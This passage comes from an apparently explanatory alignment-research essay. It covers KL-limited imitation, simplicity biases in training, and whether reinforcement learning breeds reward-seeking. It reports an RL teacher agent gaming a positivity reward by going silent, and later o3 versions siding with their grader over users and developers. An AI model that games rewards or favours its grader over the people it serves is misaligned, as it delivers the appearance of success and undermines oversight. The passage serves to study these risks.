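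The theorem also depends on the universal prior having no penalty for running time, because the changed hypothesis has to search through policies. If the search takes 2^300 steps, a penalty of one bit per doubling of running time adds 300 bits, and a real network couldn't run the search at all. Simple behaviour that needs no search would still be possible.

They found behaviour of that kind in an experiment. They used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the imitator and to play a student, and trained an agent to play the student's teacher. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and they limited the agent's total divergence to 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits.

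With the larger limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward because it counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, while the agent was establishing the pattern. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to continued silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With the smaller limit, the agent shifted toward the same behavior, but less successfully.

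With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in that many real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the teacher played by Mixtral to the one played by the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and judged Mixtral's teacher more complex or unpredictable 96 per cent of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so the total divergence matters more than the divergence per token.

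The experiment's measurements therefore support one part of the argument, that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability. The experiment doesn't test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in general. The silence was simple, but not because it earned a lot of reward. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, so applying the theorem to it remains an analogy.

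Cohen and colleagues recommend a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives two actions 90 and 10 per cent and another gives them 60 and 40, the imitator uses 60 and 10, and asks a person for help the remaining 30 per cent of the time. With high probability, the true description of the human stays among the leading hypotheses. In that case, an agent's divergence from the human is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. The imitator needs less and less help over time, but they don't know how to build a practical version.

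### What training favours

Most of these arguments assume that if a simple solution exists, training will find it. Shaw and colleagues tested this on a small task in which a transformer reads a string of 0s and 1s and decides whether the number of 1s is odd. A very short program can do this for strings of any length.

Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to minimise a variational description length. Like a two-part code, it counts bits for the model and bits for its errors, but it describes a probability distribution over the parameters instead of one exact set. Parameters take fewer bits if they cluster around a few values. They proved that, as transformers grow, the minimum of this kind of objective can approach the best compression any program could achieve, up to a constant. They also built a compact solution by hand to see whether the objective would favour it.

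| Starting parameters | What training minimised | Bits for parameters | Bits for training errors | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on strings outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution had a description about 3,000 times shorter and was the only one that worked on new lengths. Yet training from random parameters never found it, even when the objective rewarded a short description. In a simpler test, the parameters clustered around one value, while the compact solution needed several. Standard training can therefore miss such a solution even on a tiny problem. The definition of epiplexity allows for a similar gap between the best model and the one a learner finds.

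Reinforcement learning may favour simple behaviour at first and complex behaviour later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a result about an idealised learner and tests its prediction on agents in a small grid world. During training, regret (the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward) fell in sudden steps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose at each step. This measure depends on the shape of the regret function around the policy's parameters, so the experiment supports a preference for geometric simplicity but does not show whether short programs have any advantage.

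Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups. The framework addresses the question without measuring the length of programs or computations. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

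Suppose that training makes 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 environments. Only 10 updates reinforce a habit that helps in one environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that helps in every environment. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. This resembles the argument that one goal can replace many habits, but here the goal has an advantage because it is reinforced more often, and it need not have a shorter description.

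Evidence from large models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models were trained differently, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.
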